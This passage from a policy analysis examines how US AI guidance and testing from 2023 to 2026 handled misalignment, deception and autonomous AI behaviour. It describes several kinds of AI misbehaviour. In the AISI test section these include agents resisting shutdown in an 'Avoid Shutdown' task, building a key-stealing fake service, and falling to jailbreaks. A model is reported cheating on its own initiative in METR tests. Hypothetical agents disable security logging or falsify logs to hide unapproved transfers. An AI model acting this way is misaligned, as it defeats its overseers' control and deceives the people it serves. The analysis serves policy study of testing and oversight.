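| AI 800-1, first draft | July 2024 | "aid deception and obfuscation", as a form of misuse | Nothing specific to deception |
| AI 800-1, second draft | January 2025 | "Fully autonomous system", within a misuse scenario | Tests such as hacking exercises |

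### Misalignment in the generative AI guide

AI 600-1 is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023. The April 2024 draft, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), listed 12 risks. One of them, "Human-AI Configuration", was mainly about people trusting AI too much or too little. NIST put misalignment and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under the same heading. It explained that a model might not operate as intended if developers or users accidentally gave it the wrong goals or rewards. It also cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and standard safety techniques did not stop it from doing so.

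The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted misalignment to have its own category. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) argued that misalignment needs its own measurements and precautions, and can arise without any human interaction with the system. A worker who trusts a chatbot too readily needs training, but an agent that hides what it has done needs technical controls even if its users are well trained.

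MIRI conceded that current systems lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous. It still proposed specific measures:

- Testers should find out whether a system can evade or manipulate their evaluations.
- Red teams should test a powerful system as if it were working against its own safeguards.
- Developers should check whether the people operating a system understand what it is doing, including the combined effect of many small actions.
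- Companies should make sure they can shut a system down even when they have strong financial reasons to keep it running.

The final version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, published on 26 July 2024, dropped misalignment and deceptive behaviour from the "Human-AI Configuration" category and did not give them a category of their own. "Human-AI Configuration" still covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement. NIST explained that it had focused on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and had left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Future versions could add risks as evidence emerged. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* noted that NIST took care to explain this focus on the present.

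The evidence for misalignment was thin. The experiment in the April draft showed that deception could survive safety training, but the researchers had built the deception into the model themselves, so the result was poor evidence that models would become deceptive on their own.

NIST required less evidence for weapons risks, however. It kept CBRN as the first of its 12 risks, although it reported that in recent studies language models had given "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks. It introduced the danger with the words "In the future". Self-replication also had an evidence base, if studies with reassuring results count as one. Kinniment and colleagues had tested four agents in 2023 and found them far from able to replicate. NIST could have described both risks as capabilities that current models barely had and that testers should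 keep watching.

### How AI 800-1 works

AISI, NIST's AI testing centre, released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 as well. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) defines misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), keeps the definition and adds that risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It sets developers seven objectives:

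1. **Identify the risk.** Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles" and estimates how much harm the new model would add beyond what existing tools already make possible.
2. **Plan.** For each worrying capability, the developer decides which safeguards it will need, how long they will take to build and what to do if they prove inadequate.
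3. **Protect the model.** If theft would be dangerous, the developer limits staff access to the weights and guards against anyone moving large amounts of data out. It should halt or change development if it cannot keep the model secure enough.
4. **Measure.** Testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, using better prompts, scaffolding or further training. Cheap tests come first, with more realistic ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Red teams then try to get past the safeguards.
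5. **Mitigate.** The developer adds safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and leaves a margin for whatever attackers may learn later. It can restrict or delay the release.
6. **Monitor and respond.** After release, the developer looks for misuse, practises its response to emergencies and rewards outsiders who report flaws.
7. **Disclose.** It publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards and shares verified incidents with other developers.

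All of this is voluntary, and NIST allows companies to reach the objectives by other means.

The threat profile largely determines what the developer tests later. It lists the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with and the resulting harm. Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from hospitals. It would have to find a flaw in hospital software, write a program to exploit it, break in and demand payment. The model might help find the flaw and write the program, and the harm would include cancelled operations. The developer can then test the model on those two tasks and ask whether the gang could have bought the same help elsewhere.

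Suppose a hospital uses an agent to speed up its network, and the agent switches off security logging because the logging slows everything down. The developer can still describe the tasks and the harm, but has no malicious person to name as the threat actor. It could name the model instead, much as MIRI suggested for red teams. NIST does not propose this, and the idea fits poorly with NIST's definition of misuse.

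The same gap exists after release. Software that scans for misuse would not flag the hospital's requests, because they were harmless. If it did flag the agent's actions, one response NIST suggests is to restrict the user, which would penalize the hospital even though it was the victim.

Other parts of the process, such as the controls on moving large files and the tests of whether a model can complete a cyberattack alone, would still help against autonomous misbehaviour.

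### What AI 800-1 leaves out

Both drafts exclude "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". In each case the exclusion sits in a note.

Both drafts also quote the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the clause on human control. In the first draft's opening list, NIST treated the clause as describing a kind of misuse, warning that models might "aid deception and obfuscation". This wording leaves out the evasion of human control, and a model that aids deception is presumably helping a person. NIST had in effect read the clause as being about people, such as a trader who uses a model to hide forbidden deals from his bank. Yet NIST did not include deception among the known risks that the same draft told developers to consider in their threat profiles. In the second draft, it also removed deception from the opening list, without explanation.

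An appendix to the second draft does discuss autonomy, as one way to set up a test. NIST notes that most misuse involves instructions from a malicious actor, but that an AI system may carry out some of the subtasks by itself. One example is a hacking exercise in which the model finds and exploits a flaw on its own. Such a test measures how much of a criminal's work the model can take over, but gives little evidence of whether it would break into anything unasked.

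NIST generally excluded accidents, but its appendix on chemical and biological risks suggested that organisations might assess "unintentional harm from researchers or organizations lacking sufficient safety expertise". This exception did not cover harm caused by a careless or misaligned AI agent.

### Responses to the exclusion

Few commenters wanted NIST to rewrite the guide around autonomous misbehaviour. In *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), MIRI acknowledged that the guide covered only misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It also warned that the dangers interact, because a criminal in a hurry may run a powerful model without security precautions and cause an accident that a careful company would have avoided.

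The Center for AI Policy called misalignment an "equally important and parallel" concern in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and asked NIST to write similar guidelines for it or expand the existing ones to cover it. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, but the second draft still covered only misuse.

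In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the narrower objection that NIST's guide should either cover accidental misuse or make clear in its title that it dealt only with deliberate misuse. NIST kept the title, but its later remark about inexpert researchers partly addressed accidental misuse.

Several groups wanted the existing process to cover AI agents. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a submission from the research organisation GovAI, Schuett, Williams and colleagues wanted monitoring after release to take account of them. The Center for Data Innovation, in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was concerned that one act of misuse could spread through networks of agents. The Institute for Security and Technology came closest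 to addressing autonomous misbehaviour. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) warned about agents that stray beyond their intended scope and suggested dealing with them under the objective on monitoring and response. This would be a modest change, requiring developers to look for unauthorised actions by the agent as well as malicious requests from the user.

### Measurement and mandate

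NIST did not defend the exclusion in AI 800-1 at length. It referred developers to other guidance, including AI 600-1, for the remaining risks. But NIST had removed misalignment from the list of risks in AI 600-1 by the time the first draft of AI 800-1 appeared. AI 600-1 included advice on biased outputs and emotionally attached users, but had no entry for a system pursuing the wrong goal.

Autonomy is certainly hard to measure, but that does not seem a better reason, because NIST devoted a whole section of each draft to how hard misuse is to measure and still wrote the guidance. It warned that test results may not carry over to the real world, that safeguards are often brittle and that testers struggle to imitate criminals. Imitation is in one respect less of a problem in tests for autonomous misbehaviour, because testers already have the model whose behaviour they want to predict. They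 face a different problem if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Commenters who agreed that the measurements were poor drew opposite conclusions. SIIA, the software trade body, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" wherever it could not offer technical guidance. MIRI thought great uncertainty about a powerful model could make a wide release inappropriate, and warned against treating a risk as small just because nobody could measure it. NIST moved closer to SIIA, conceding in a note in the second draft that developers may be unable to fully meet some objectives, and that the practices may then only help them make progress.

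The second draft was also less strict about acceptable risk. In the first, NIST asked developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for every threat profile. MIRI had asked for independent review of these thresholds and for numerical limits, such as a maximum one-in-1,000 chance that a release would kill more than 1,000 people. In the second draft, NIST asked developers only to consider risk in light of their "organizational risk tolerances". MIRI had feared that developers would routinely use weak arguments to show they met a threshold, and would then use such arguments about misalignment, where they would be even less reliable. Without thresholds, companies have less need for such arguments, but it is also harder for outsiders to hold companies accountable.

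The best defence of NIST's choice is that the order named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. The second draft has an appendix on cyber misuse and another on chemical and biological misuse, and staff with limited time could reasonably start there. But the order's instruction to write guidelines on safety, security and trustworthiness covered much more than misuse, so NIST could also have written about autonomy. A guide to misuse alone is a sensible division of labour if a guide to the other risks follows.

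### Unfinished drafts and later work on agents

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the consultation closed. The guide appears to have stalled without a final version, although a March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025. NIST has not announced a replacement.

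AI 600-1 is final but has not changed since July 2024, according to an unsigned web guide titled *NIST AI 600-1*. The guide calls the lack of material on agents AI 600-1's main gap and lists three newer pieces of work at NIST, all from early 2026.

In January, NIST published an outline for adapting its standard catalogue of security controls to AI systems that make predictions. It also planned versions for generative AI and for agents, but gave no dates for them. Controls for agents might limit which files an agent can open or which payments it can make. They would work in much the same way whether the agent had misread its instructions or a criminal had hijacked it.

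CAISI, the renamed AISI, began an initiative on agents in February. The web guide describes it as the first sign that guidance on agents will follow, although NIST had not scheduled an agent companion to AI 600-1. AI 800-4, a report on gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release, came out in March. It sorts monitoring into six categories and finds the largest gap in human factors.

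## Government testing of frontier models before 2025

AISI, the NIST institute that drafted the guidance on misuse, also tested models. In October 2024 Biden told it to test what models could do autonomously, which he had not previously told any agency to do. AISI's published tests measured some of the relevant abilities, mostly under other names, but did not measure whether a model would use them without being asked.

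### A testing institute without regulatory power

Commerce announced AISI in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order. The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted it to lead the government's evaluation of the most advanced models, help develop testing standards and give researchers places to study "emerging AI risks". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly, who had helped push the order forward at the White House, as its first director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

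In *U.S. AI Safety Institute*, a set of slides from June, Kelly (2024) planned to start with capabilities that could threaten national security. She gave more detail the next month in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (CSIS, 2024). She said AISI was "not a regulatory organization" and that its best practices were not requirements. It could draw on defence and intelligence staff for cyber risks, and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for biological risks. She named no department with similar expertise in autonomy.

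Kelly also said that AISI would look at any model with substantially better capabilities, whether or not its training had passed the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. This made AISI's remit better suited than the reporting requirement to addressing risks from model autonomy.

On 29 August 2024 AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each memorandum of understanding would give AISI access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two sides would also do research together on measuring and reducing risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements jointly with its British counterpart, and Kelly called the agreements "just the start" in THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In July she had said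 all the leading developers had committed to work with AISI on testing, but only these two signed in August.

NIST announced no list of subjects to test, no minimum period of access and no requirement that companies wait for the results before releasing a model. If AISI had found that a model could keep restarting itself after engineers stopped it, AISI could have told the developer and recommended a fix, but the developer could still have released the model immediately.

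### The list in the October 2024 memorandum

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave AISI 180 days to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models before their release. The testing was "subject to private sector cooperation", so the deadline applied only to AISI and no company was required to take part. The tests had to cover four capabilities named in the memorandum.

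| Wording | Who acts | Example of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| "aid offensive cyber operations" | A person, with the model's help | The model finds a flaw that a hacker can exploit |
| "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons" | A person, with the model's help | The model corrects a mistake in a plan to make nerve gas |
| "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | The model | An agent breaks into a server and steals its files without further help |
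| "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities" | The model, perhaps for a person | An agent trains a smaller model to write malware and sets it running |

AISI also had to test for any other risks it identified.

The verbs in the first two entries, "aid" and "accelerate", imply that the model is helping with somebody else's project, while "autonomously carry out", in the entry on autonomous behaviour, makes the model the one that acts. This wording covers an agent that a criminal starts and leaves unsupervised for a weekend. It can also cover an agent that nobody told to do harm, although the word "malicious" makes that case harder to classify. For example, a tester might hesitate to call an agent malicious if it switched off a hospital's security logging to speed up the network.

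Malicious behaviour can be read as behaviour that would be malicious in a person, such as stealing a password. Testers would then only need to find out whether the model can do it. This reading fits the rest of the sentence, because all the entries concern a model's capabilities. Testers would need to consider whether a model tends to steal passwords unasked only if AISI added that as another risk.

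The entry on building other models covers only models with "such capabilities", meaning hacking, weapons and malicious behaviour, so an agent that trains a better spam filter falls outside it. The list does not name self-replication, which also fits the entry's wording poorly because a model that installs a copy of itself has not developed another model. It does not name deception either, although the memorandum adopts the 2023 order's definitions, including the one with the human-control clause.

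Other passages are broader. Biden defined AI safety as reducing harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior", which includes autonomous misbehaviour. Beyond the first round of tests, he also told Commerce to build a lasting ability to test models before release for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The last of these doesn't require malice and could cover an agent's ability to work for days without supervision.

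AISI's guidance had to cover how developers should measure capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, deal with harassment and impersonation, and prevent "malicious or improper use". AISI could add topics, but Biden did not tell it to explain how developers should test for autonomy. He also listed nine risks that defence and intelligence agencies should manage in their own use of AI. The list includes poor performance, leaks of training data and unintended danger to life or property, but has no entry for a system that exceeds its authority.

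### Which agency received which subject

| Subject | Unclassified testing | Classified or specialist testing | First deadline for the specialist work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI | NSA | 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Energy Department | 120 days |
| Biological and chemical | AISI | Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI to plan it | 210 days |
| Autonomy | AISI | None assigned | None |

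The NSA had to develop fast, classified tests of how much models could speed up cyberattacks "if misused". The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. It would test the model both as supplied and after modifications that might make it more dangerous. The Energy Department would report to the president every year and recommend any corrections needed. All agencies that tested models had to send AISI their results within 30 days.

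AISI was the only government evaluator for autonomy. This is easier to defend than the table suggests. A nuclear evaluator needs secret information to judge whether a model's answer would help build a bomb, but an evaluator can check whether an agent has set up a copy of itself without a security clearance. AISI also had suitable staff. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their outputs.

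The disadvantage was that testing for autonomy depended on one new institute. If AISI stopped testing for hacking, the NSA would still do so, but the public text gave no other agency a duty to continue the work on autonomy. A classified annex covers other matters, of which Biden publicly identified only adversaries' use of AI.

### The joint tests of Claude and o1

AISI and its British counterpart tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Biden signed the memorandum two days later, so its list is unlikely to have shaped that test unless AISI had seen a draft. Both institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

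The institutes tested both models on biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. They also tried to get past Claude's safeguards with "jailbreaks", inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that most of the public jailbreaks AISI tried succeeded. The institutes did not publish a similar test of o1, perhaps because the version they had lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version.

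In the biology tests, AISI mostly used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did much worse than human experts on most of them, but sometimes beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialised software. In the other domains the model usually worked as an agent on an isolated computer, with tools for running commands and editing files. It continued until it finished or reached a limit on time or steps. Many of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string of text.

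The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with all four of those models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US machine-learning tasks, average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
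| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the machine-learning tasks, 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting program and 100% meant matching the best human result. An apprentice was someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed about as well as the older models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of them could.

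Most of the differences in the table are too small to support a ranking. The upgraded Claude was the subject of the first exercise and a comparison model in the second. Between the two, its score on the apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%, and its score on the machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to 49%. AISI had changed the number of attempts and the limits on each machine-learning run, which may explain part of the fall. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so its scores may understate what the finished model could do.

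The institutes gave the companies their findings before the models were released, but published the Claude results four weeks after release and the o1 results 13 days after. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as evidence that a model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities in a limited time, and had spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost.

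### Whether the software tasks measured autonomy

The domain closest to autonomy in the joint exercises was software and AI development. Neither exercise had a domain called autonomy, though UK AISI had used "Autonomous Systems" as a heading for its own tests of publicly available models six months before the Claude test.

The institutes explained that a model might be unable to help with a cyberattack itself but still help someone build another model that could. This closely matches the memorandum's entry on developing other models. For its part of the test, AISI used a public set of machine-learning tasks, such as training a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. The agent had internet access and broad permissions on its own isolated system, and nobody helped it once it started. AISI was therefore measuring one part of autonomy, the ability to keep making progress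 on a technical task. But the tasks were well-defined and self-contained, and none required the agent to obtain money or avoid being noticed.

The British tasks came closer to testing for loss of control. METR had devised just over half of the original task groups, and two of those in the o1 test would fit easily into an evaluation of self-replication. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe one called "Avoid Shutdown", in which the agent has to make sure that a program writes a particular value to a file after the agent has stopped running, while an adversary tries to prevent this, for example by killing the agent's processes. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 57% of the task's 28 versions, compared with 71% for the upgraded Claude.

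In the other task, the agent builds a fake version of Anthropic's online service that steals customers' access keys. An agent with such keys could run models at someone else's expense. o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institutes filed both tasks under software engineering, and NIST's public summary mentions neither.

British testers also gave o1 long cyber tasks that combined several skills. These tasks are probably the best match for "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The model could do the tasks suited to a technically skilled person without security training, but none at apprentice level or above. The testers drew no strong conclusion because they had not designed the tasks to cover the subject thoroughly. AISI listed autonomous persistence, movement through a network and evasion of defences among the abilities that might need new kinds of tests.

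The exercises therefore measured parts of autonomy, most clearly in the British tests. The testers told o1 what to do, so all the measurements were of its capability.

To test propensity, the institutes could have given the agent an ordinary job, such as repairing a database, without mentioning survival, and left a notice in the server's files that an administrator would stop the agent at noon. The testers would count how often the agent left a hidden process behind, and how often it admitted this in its final report. If it never left one in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate in that setting would probably be below 0.3%. This would be reassuring only if the agent hadn't recognised the test, and the agent might still behave differently in another setting.

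AISI could have adapted its machine-learning tasks in a similar way, by putting the answers to the final test in a folder marked off limits and checking whether an agent opened it when its own attempts stalled. An agent that did so would be cheating on its own initiative, as GPT-5.6 Sol later did in METR's tests. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its accounts would learn more from that result than from the agent's skill at classifying sea creatures.

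OpenAI (2024) acknowledged in its o1 system card that better reasoning could increase some risks. Its red teamers looked for "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. OpenAI said they examined the model's default behaviour as well as its responses to deliberate attacks.

### The taskforce of November 2024

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results came out, AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate research and testing across the government, including joint risk assessments and red-teaming. The announcement, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists five domains, followed by "and more": nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

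NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the memorandum, but its list of areas includes infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, which Biden had not told AISI to test, and does not name autonomous behaviour or the automated development of other models, which he had. In the announcement, NIST also described the taskforce's purpose partly as preventing adversaries from "misusing American innovation".

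The taskforce's membership may explain the choice of domains. AISI chaired the taskforce, whose first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies already had experts in weapons, disease and computer attacks. The work on the o1 test was similarly divided, with specialists from the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency helping with the cyber tests, and others from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helping with biology. NIST mentions no outside agency helping with the software tasks.

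As chair of the taskforce, AISI could still have raised autonomy, and the phrase "and more" left room for it. The taskforce continued after AISI was renamed CAISI, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

### How close autonomy came to being policy

Among Biden's policies, the reporting duty in the 2023 order comes closest to matching the memorandum. The duty was mandatory, but companies had to report tests for self-replication only if they had chosen to run them. Under the memorandum, the government would do the testing, but only on models that companies chose to share. The two policies could have made up for each other's weaknesses. For example, if a company had not tested for self-replication, AISI could have done so when the company next shared a model.

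The memorandum probably came closest to making autonomy a working part of federal policy, because it required a named office to test for it by a fixed date. AISI had no more legal power over cyber or biological risks than over autonomy, since it couldn't stop a company from releasing a model whatever it found. But the other subjects had specialist agencies, classified testing and instructions to write guidance, while for autonomy AISI had a few British tasks to build on.

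The NSA and the Energy Department had until 21 February 2025 to develop their tests, and AISI had until 22 April to test two models. AISI's first report to the president was due on 21 July. Biden left office on 20 January, before any of these deadlines.

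## The revocation of the order in 2025 and the cyber-based definition of 2026

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 AI order, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The revocation also removed the AI order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the White House did not create another category of dangerous model until June 2026. The new category, the "covered frontier model", is defined by a model's cyber capabilities and omits CBRN weapons and the evasion of human control.

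### The two orders of January 2025

None of the reasons Trump gave in Executive Order 14148 concerned AI, and nothing in the text deals with controlling AI systems. He accused the Biden administration of "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and criticised its diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation. The words "biological" and "cyber" appear only in the titles of other revoked orders, one on Covid testing and one on the line of succession in the National Cyber Director's office.

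Trump had given a reason specific to AI during the 2024 campaign. He promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. He repeated this argument on 23 January 2025 in the White House's *Executive Order 14179*, which described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation, made "global AI dominance" the national goal and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He named national security as one purpose of dominance, but did not mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. He therefore did not argue in either order that the dangers in the 2023 definition were unreal, or that reporting was a poor way to deal with them.

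Executive Order 14179 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that might obstruct the new goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, or propose to do so, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. An agency could keep a measure that presented no obstacle, such as a voluntary guide to testing. The order was therefore milder than Klare (2026) suggests in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which says that Trump told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models.

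Biden's national security memoranda went through a separate review. Executive Order 14148 gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of them Trump should rescind, so the October 2024 memorandum on AI stayed in force for the time being.

### What lapsed and what survived

| Instrument | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a dual-use foundation model | Lapsed | Quotations and borrowings remained in other documents |
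| Reporting duty | Lapsed | Commerce kept its general power to survey companies under section 705 |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Unfinished | Commerce had not made it final when the order fell |
| NIST's AI 600-1, on generative AI | Survived | Still voluntary, and unchanged since July 2024 |
| NIST's AI 800-1, on misuse | Unfinished | No final version followed the second draft of January 2025 |
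| AISI | Survived | Renamed CAISI in June 2025 |
| October 2024 memorandum | Survived until 5 June 2026 | Trump then replaced it |

AISI could continue after the order was revoked because Commerce had set it up within NIST. According to the AI Law Wiki (2026), it was still part of NIST in May 2026, under its new name, and was signing testing agreements with more developers.

The revocation affected self-replication and deception differently. Developers covered by the 2023 order no longer had an enforceable duty to report any self-replication tests they ran, unless Commerce sent them another survey.

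On deception, the revocation mostly removed a phrase, the human-control clause, because the order had never explicitly required developers to report deception. The clause still had some value because it gave officials a reason to ask about deception and gave Congress wording to copy. It also outlasted the order for a while, since Biden had adopted the order's definitions in the October 2024 memorandum, and revoking an order does not necessarily remove a definition that another document has borrowed.

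The instruction in Biden's memorandum that AISI test models for autonomous malicious behaviour formally remained in force for more than 16 months after Trump took office. Trump ended it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance. The public text of the new memorandum contains no comparable instruction and does not mention CAISI or the Commerce Department. It assigns new testing methods to the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may deal with autonomy. CAISI could still test for autonomous behaviour by agreement with developers, but it no longer had a published presidential instruction to do so.

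### Covered frontier models

A hacking scare led the White House to return to defining dangerous models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May officials were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and that some wanted the government to have first access but not the power to block a release.

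Trump took roughly that position on 2 June in the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up two things with help from other offices. One was a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting White House advisers, CISA and others.

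The other was a voluntary framework for reviewing covered models. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These might be power companies or banks, which would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order puts the partners' access between the government's and the public's, though many news reports describe the 30 days as coming before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the review and no interval between the partners' access and the public's.

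| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Broad data, generally with self-supervision | No condition |
| **Size** | At least tens of billions of parameters | No condition |
| **Range of uses** | Wide | No condition |
| **Trigger** | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, or easy modification to reach it | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
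| **Named dangers** | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks, by implication |
| **Models with safeguards** | Expressly included | Not addressed |
| **Who decides** | No official named | NSA director |
| **Consequence for developers** | Reports to Commerce, above a computing threshold | Voluntary government access |

Dropping the conditions on training, size and range of uses could widen the category. The 2026 definition could cover a small model that only finds and exploits software flaws, which the 2023 definition would have excluded for both its size and its narrow range of uses.

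The narrower trigger matters more, because only one of the three invented models used earlier to test the 2023 definition, the expert hacker Birch, would plausibly be a covered frontier model. Alder, which could help an amateur plan the production of a dangerous virus, could fall outside the category because a cyber benchmark does not measure biology. Cedar, which moved a company's money without approval and falsified the log, would also fall outside it, since it needed no hacking skill to deceive its manager.

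A cyber benchmark could still catch some models that might escape human control. A model that can break into well-defended networks unaided might also be able to break out of its developer's test environment, though the benchmark would not measure whether it tends to do so. It is also unclear which version of a model officials would test. A version that refuses dangerous requests might score below the threshold, then exceed it once a user got around the refusals. The 2023 definition addressed this problem in its last sentence.

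Some objections concerned who decides whether a model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final determination belongs to the head of an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order gives NIST a consultative role in building the process but does not name it among those the NSA director must consult about the determination. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, even though the review is voluntary, and that the agency need share the results only "as appropriate". The think tank IAPS noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine whether a model is covered. Because the threshold is classified, a developer may be unable to check whether officials applied it correctly.

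### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Trump had specified that the order's section on frontier models did not authorize a compulsory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted models by other means when it sent Anthropic a letter demanding that the company suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

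The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic described it as an export controls directive citing "national security authorities". According to The American Bazaar, the company said it had received little detailed explanation but understood that officials feared someone could jailbreak the models and use them to find software flaws. If so, the government's most forceful known action against an AI model up to then was a response to possible misuse. The demand restricted who could use the models, which is a sensible way to keep them from foreign hackers but does little about a model that misbehaves while working for an approved user.

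Anthropic called the demand a "misunderstanding". According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the models came back after Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. By then, OpenAI had also restricted a release at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited for official approval before the general launch in July.

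Critics on both sides of politics concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order created a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress agreed, although it accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It also called the suspension a "stark contradiction" of the order. That overstates the legal conflict, because Trump had only denied that this one section authorised licensing, and Commerce relied on export controls. The criticism is fair in practice, because a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model for review knows that the government has withdrawn a rival's product under criteria the public has never seen, a complaint made in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and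 the troubling precedent it sets*.

### The unpublished framework

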